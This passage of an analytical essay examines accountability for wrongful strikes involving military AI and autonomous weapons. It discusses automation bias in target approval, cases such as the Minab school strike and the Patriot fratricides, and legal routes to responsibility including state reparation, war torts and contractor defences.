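The strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was a worse mistake, also made far from combat. A missile destroyed the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children.

*The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to that report, officers had used outdated intelligence to draw up the target coordinates.

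American forces are known to have used AI software to help process targets during the campaign, and members of Congress asked whether it had played a part in choosing the school. The claim that AI selected the building, or led the people who approved the strike to overlook the mistake, is an allegation.

The reported error could have happened without AI, because nobody noticed that a building on an old target list had become a school. Software might have passed the old entry along faster, or a better program might have flagged the difference between the list and recent satellite pictures. Requiring a person's final approval would have helped only if that person had looked at something newer than the list.

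### The replies to Heller

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that Heller makes the opposite mistake from the one he criticises, because he compares human soldiers, with all their flaws, to an ideal machine. They traced some of his evidence for machine accuracy to the companies selling the products. A 94.78% figure for object recognition came from a company's own material, and a figure of nearly 95% for detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed guns in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

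This criticism is fair. Recognition software keeps improving, but its accuracy in a shopping mall doesn't show how often it will be wrong on a smoky battlefield where the enemy is trying to fool it. Schwarz and Renic also object morally to machines killing people. Shany (2025) shares this objection in *Programmed to Obey* and opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than humans.

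Marta Bo, who co-wrote the Stockholm study on criminal responsibility, doubts that anyone can compare human and machine targeting errors. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that there are no good statistics on how often humans err, and that states do not agree on how many errors to tolerate from a machine. She also thinks that the two kinds of error are too entangled to count separately, because people label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the software then influences what other people decide to attack.

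Her point about entanglement is a persuasive account of how mistakes arise, but an army could still compare results. It could count how many civilians two different combinations of people and machines harm in similar conditions, without first deciding which part of each was to blame.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon only in the kinds of combat where the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city. He says this is a prediction that evidence could refute.

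He cites the psychological studies and marksmanship statistics to show that human performance can be measured. In an army simulation described in his earlier article, a quarter of the soldiers could not hit six targets out of ten. Marksmanship matters for bystanders, but it is a measure of whether the bullet goes where the soldier aims, and the girls in Kunar were victims of a different problem.

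Heller also places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, which makes his position stricter than his critics suggest. If Bo is right that nobody has a proper benchmark for human error, states would struggle to show that their weapons meet the test and would have to postpone many launches that Heller might eventually welcome.

### Approving what a machine recommends

A person who approves or supervises what a machine proposes has a role between those of the rifleman and the person who launches an autonomous weapon. The main worry with this role is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically.

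Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 it misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and both crew members died. On April 2 it misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the second case, according to CNA, the operator ordered the firing units to switch to operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. An early-warning aircraft had been reporting the jet as friendly, but the operator had not been monitoring the available information.

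A human was supervising the Patriot system and could have prevented the attack, but accepted its classification of the target. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. The operator's order was also closer to launching an autonomous system than to firing a weapon, because it let the Patriot engage a target he had not checked.

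Heller reviews research suggesting that automation bias is hard to fix. It affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. Warning people that the machine may be wrong does not prevent the bias, and can lead them to trust the machine too little instead. A reliable machine may even make the bias worse, because people who have seen it succeed many times stop looking for failures.

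Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers described some advisers as highly competent and others as less so.

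People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected whether they changed their minds.

This is more hopeful than Heller's account, since it suggests that a good understanding of AI offers some protection. It also suggests a risk for armies, because a short training course might take soldiers who know little about AI and are wary of it to the level of knowledge at which people are most likely to trust it too much. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since Heller's studies were largely about expertise in a task, whereas Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity with AI. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were also members of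 the public answering a survey, not people under attack.

In practice, people can approve targets very quickly. Bo cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that users of an American system, Project Maven, could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

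Heller accepts that automation bias is a reasonable fear but argues that it does harm only when the machine's recommendation is wrong. When the recommendation is right, he says, a sceptical human is more likely to be the problem. He concludes that we want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapons.

A reviewer's job is to catch the particular recommendations that are wrong, and nobody knows in advance which those are. In an invented example, software marks 1,000 targets and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 through, while a hurried one who catches 10% lets 45 through. If the software also lets the army attack 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, at the same error rate, even the careful reviewer lets 100 through. A human in the loop can therefore reduce the share of strikes that are wrong while the number of wrong strikes rises.

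*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. It treats the spread of modern AI into more kinds of operation as more urgent than autonomy itself. If the minimum required only a person's approval, someone could meet it by spending 20 seconds and clicking a button. To do much good, it would also have to specify what the person must be able to see and how much time they get to look at it.

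### Whether the human reduces wrongful strikes

A person at the trigger prevents a wrongful strike by noticing something that the machine or the planners missed, in time to act on it. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan did this, though too late for many of the victims. The Patriot operator did not check useful information that was within reach, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misread good information.

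The benefit of a human at the trigger depends heavily on where the attack takes place. A sailor facing a supersonic missile has almost no time to notice anything, but a soldier on a street may have more. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader who argues for keeping humans in charge of lethal decisions, gives the example of a child crouching beside a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks soldiers can use context and behaviour to tell these apart, while a computer only compares patterns.

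Ramos and Heller disagree sharply about whether machines could ever do this well, but much less about where to use autonomous weapons now. Ramos accepts that they may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, and Heller expects them to surpass people first in the air and at sea. Neither has shown that a machine does better than a soldier on a crowded street.

A human at the trigger who can see the target and has time to think probably reduces wrongful strikes, although the evidence is mostly examples. One who has 20 seconds and sees only what the software shows may reduce them very little. None of the studies supports treating human approval as a measure of safety.

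### Whether a wrongful strike is easier to trace

Even a human who prevents no mistakes might make it easier to find out who was responsible for them. Ramos gives a candid account of how this can work. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised his men to fire, and they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his sight.

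Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Nobody had to trace software and settings to find out who had authorised the shooting. He could also explain what he had heard, whom he had trusted and why he had judged that an enemy was there.

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon can accept responsibility as quickly as a human at the trigger, and can explain the launch, but not why the weapon picked one vehicle rather than another. A human at the trigger can explain that choice, which would be an advantage even if humans made as many mistakes as the weapon.

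But a human's explanation can be sincere and wrong. Members of the *Vincennes* crew said the airliner was descending, but investigators learned otherwise from the data Aegis had recorded. In Zaporizhzhia, too, investigators got some of their best evidence from a drone's computer. A wrongful strike is easiest to trace when investigators can question a person and check the answers against a record. Ramos himself thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome in 2009. If such a system kept a log, it would also help investigators.

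Having a human in the loop can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that blame stayed on the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying. She fears that courts will also blame the operators of AI targeting systems, who may have had little real control.

In the Patriot case, an inquiry could easily have stopped at the operator's obvious mistake. CNA also lists four factors for which other people were responsible: the decision on where to place the batteries, the failure to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, the early-warning crew's failure to work towards a shared picture of the airspace, and training that did not emphasise checking other sources.

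In Minab, people reportedly made the key decisions, but the person who approved the strike may not have been the one who should have corrected the target list. Even when investigators can name the people involved, as they could after the Kunduz hospital attack, there may be no trial.

How much a human approval helps an investigator depends on what the human did before giving it. The approval is good evidence of what an officer knew if the officer studied the video, asked whether there were children and wrote down why the target was military. If the officer spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, the log will contain a name and a time but little about why anyone thought the man was a fighter.

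## Who else could be made to answer

If a court acquits the officer who launched an autonomous weapon, or if nobody prosecutes, the victims may still have a claim against the officer's state. Several writers would also hold designers, officials or manufacturers accountable, which would mostly require new laws.

### The state

Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian affairs journal, notes that a state's duty to make reparation for unlawful acts also applies when the act involves AI. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, which repeats a much older rule, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Nobody has to prove what they intended. A state can therefore owe reparation for an attack like the one on the Kunduz hospital even if it prosecutes no one.

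The equivalence argument is strongest here, because the soldier who fires and the officer who launches both act for the state. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, adds that a state answers for what the weapons it fields do, whether lawyers compare them to rifles or to soldiers.

The claimant must still show that the state broke a rule, and a reasonable mistake often breaks none. *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which "mere poor military judgment" is not by itself a failure to take precautions. States owe nothing for civilians they lawfully kill, according to *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026). So if a careful launch kills an excavator driver, his family may have no claim even against the state, and the same may be true after a careful rifle shot.

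### Why victims rarely receive anything

Even a good claim may bring the victims nothing, because it belongs to their government. Crootof explains that governments regularly give up such claims in peace treaties, and that a government that receives money can spend it on general rebuilding. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. In 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, but China, Russia, France and the United States had not.

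After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

Some of the families had also sued in the United States and lost. American law allows many negligence claims against the government but excludes those that arise from combat in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave three reasons for this exception. Congress did not want the fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate a few of them for negligence. And few Americans would want to punish their own forces for defending themselves.

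The court added that it does not matter whether the missiles are "smart" or dumb. The law again treats firing and launching alike, since neither gives the victims a claim. But the court's first reason is less convincing for an officer who has an hour to plan a launch than for a sailor under fire. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that states' near-blanket immunity comes from policy choices rather than legal doctrine, and that courts should let civilians sue.

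Armies sometimes pay victims voluntarily. Crootof cites a figure of about $32 million for US payments to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Victims can't demand such a payment, though, and the army does not have to explain the strike.

The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia cannot take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, because Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. Their best hope is probably the claims commission that Ukraine and other states have been working to create. A claim there could rest on the invasion itself, so the families might not have to prove how the drone chose its target. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, objects that one-off bodies like this help only politically popular groups of victims.

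### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim money. In 2016 Crootof proposed that a state should be strictly liable in tort whenever an autonomous weapon it fields commits a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, meaning that it would have to pay even if nobody was careless. Claimants would have to prove the violation, the harm and whose weapon it was, but not negligence, which she thinks would be nearly impossible to prove for such complex systems. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

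Domestic law often applies strict liability to dangerous animals, so the owner pays for a bite however good the fence was. A negligence rule encourages armies to take care over each launch. Strict liability also gives them a reason to launch less often, because even careful launches can cost them money. In the invented valley example, a headquarters that ordered ten missions could expect about seven wrong strikes and would have to budget for all of them, even if no court could convict anybody.

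The weakness of the 2016 proposal is that it still requires a violation. If the launch was careful and therefore lawful, the state could argue that it owes nothing, even though Crootof designed the scheme for such cases. Her later article of the same name, *War Torts* (2022), proposes that states pay for lawful as well as unlawful acts that harm civilians, which would also cover the rifleman's reasonable mistake.

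If states adopted only the 2016 version, the excavator driver's family could have a better claim than the family of a farmer shot by a rifleman. An army might also avoid strict liability by having someone spend 20 seconds approving each target, so that the weapon no longer counted as autonomous.

Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that a rule close to strict liability is likely to upset the existing balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. For instance, if an army hides rocket launchers among houses, its enemy could have to pay compensation for the neighbours' deaths. A claims body could split the compensation between the two sides, but it would then have to judge how each had fought.

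The largest obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay. Crootof suggests a special tribunal in which independent lawyers could sue on the victims' behalf. She thinks states have a reason to accept it, because after a disaster for which nobody is guilty, the public will demand a culprit and courts may stretch the criminal law to find one. But a state can also pay without admitting anything, as the United States did after Flight 655.

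### Kendall's duty and the named official

In 2024 Kendall was still asking whether the user, the designer, the tester or somebody in the chain of command should be held accountable (Breaking Defense, *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?*, 2024). In his 2026 book, he wanted designers, testers, buyers, the people who field a weapon, its operators and political decision-makers to have a legal duty to ensure that the weapon complies with the rules.

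He would normally require proof of intent or some degree of negligence, but would allow strict liability "in some cases". He doesn't specify which cases, or whether the penalty would be prison or money. Making a defence ministry pay when nobody was at fault would be reasonable, but imprisoning a tester who did nothing wrong would be unjust.

Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime, even for autonomous weapons. She argues that accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a criminal, and that the few prosecutions would look political. This is persuasive when applied to officers in battle, but less so for an official who has months to read the test reports before approving a weapon.

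Kendall also suggests that one designated official and organisation should test the weapon and verify its compliance, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Prosecutors could then charge that official with certifying a weapon that had failed its tests or had never been tested at night. If the official could also withdraw the certificate, they could ground every weapon with the same software after one bad strike, long before any trial.

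A certificate can cover the weapon but not the place where someone launches it. It could also give everyone else an excuse, since a commander could say that the weapon was certified and its designer could say that the official had accepted the design. An official who works for the force that wants the weapon quickly will be under pressure to sign. The scheme also depends on governments passing laws that expose their own ministers to trial.

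### The companies that build the weapons

Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the Geneva experts' report for giving no responsibility to the technology companies, which closely guard their commercial secrets. He wants them to be liable but does not say what a victim would have to prove. In an ordinary product liability case, the victim must show that a defect caused the harm. But if a munition mistakes an excavator for a tank, its maker may have told the army to expect such errors, and a court might not call that a defect.

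The families from Flight 655 also sued companies involved in building the Aegis system, alleging design defects, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of those claims too. American contractors have two other important defences, each named after a Supreme Court case:

- The *Boyle* defence protects a supplier from claims over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.
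- The *Yearsley* defence protects a contractor who did what the government validly authorised.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this protection in April in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A wounded soldier had sued Fluor, a military contractor, for failing to supervise an employee, a Taliban operative who blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The justices let the suit proceed by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. Two months earlier, the court had ruled that *Yearsley* is a defence and not an immunity from suit. A contractor who loses on this point before trial must therefore wait for a final judgment to appeal, as Manfredi (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*.

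*Hencely* was about services rather than weapons, but the court restated that *Boyle* generally does not protect stock models or features the government did not specify. If the Pentagon specified a drone's range and payload but not how its software should tell an excavator from a tank, the maker might have no *Boyle* defence. If the Pentagon approved the recognition software in detail and the maker disclosed its error rate, the defence would probably succeed, and the disclosure would be evidence of what the army knew.

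The dissenting justices feared that such trials would expose sensitive documents and put commanders under cross-examination. For victims, access to that evidence may matter as much as compensation. But the plaintiff in *Hencely* was an American soldier suing under South Carolina law, and a foreign civilian hit by a missile would have a harder time. Congress could also restore the contractors' protection by statute, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out.

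None of this helps much in the Zaporizhzhia case. Nvidia made the drone's computer, but a claim against the company would be weak because the computer is a general-purpose part, and most courts can't reach the Russians who turned it into a weapon.

### What investigators would need

Each of these routes needs evidence, and often the military or the manufacturer holds it.

| Record | What it could show | Who is likely to hold it |
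|---|---|---|
| Mission settings | The area, time and target profile that someone chose | The unit that launched, and sometimes the wreckage |
| Intelligence from before the launch | What the officer could have known about civilians | The military |
| Sensor log | What the weapon detected before it struck | The weapon itself, unless it transmitted the data |
| Software version | Whether the weapon ran the software that the army had tested | The military and the manufacturer |
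| Test results | Which errors people already knew about | The manufacturer, the testers and the buyers |

Investigators may learn little from the code alone. Crootof quotes a warning that teams write programs of millions of lines that no single member fully knows. But if investigators had both the sensor log and the exact version of the software used in the strike, they could run the software on the log and see whether the mistake recurred. They could not do this if the army had since updated the software and kept no copy of the old version.

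The United States drafted a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by 2024. It calls for documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. West (2024) discusses this commitment in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, which argues that command and state responsibility are enough to keep people accountable. Internal audits may prevent some bad launches, but victims and foreign courts would still depend on the military to release the records.

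When a drone has flown without a link to an operator, investigators have only what survives the explosion and any records the unit kept. The code recovered from the Zaporizhzhia drone is good evidence of what its makers and operators wanted it to hit, but it does not show what was in the cameras' view in the last seconds. Engineers could add a hardened recorder like an airliner's, but armies would worry about the enemy finding it. The next drone's code may also be encrypted.

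The missing seconds matter most when a prosecutor has to prove intent or a victim has to prove a defect. Under the wider version of war torts, the families would need to prove only that the drone was Russian and that it killed their relatives.

### Whether spreading liability lets everyone escape

Human Rights Watch worried that operators, programmers and manufacturers would each blame the others. Crootof replies that courts deal with such disputes all the time. That is true of disputes over who did what. But in criminal law, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, contributing to an unlawful attack is not enough for guilt without the required mental element.

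Suppose a tester skips the night trials to meet a deadline, a buyer overlooks the gap in the report, and an officer who knows nothing of this launches the weapon at dusk. It kills a family in a van. None of the three was reckless, and a court can't add their modest mistakes together to convict one of them. Kendall's longer list of responsible people would change that only if negligence were enough for guilt.

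Naming one official in advance would give investigators a place to start, but that person might take the blame for other people's failures, as the Patriot operator could have done.

The cost of compensation is easier to divide than guilt. A state that has to pay the victims in full can then discipline the officer and try to recover part of the cost from the manufacturer. It could not avoid paying by blaming the tester, the buyer or the officer, since all three were working for it. The van family's relatives could be paid without knowing which of the three had failed. They might still want to know, and the settlement over Flight 655 shows that a state can pay without saying who was at fault.
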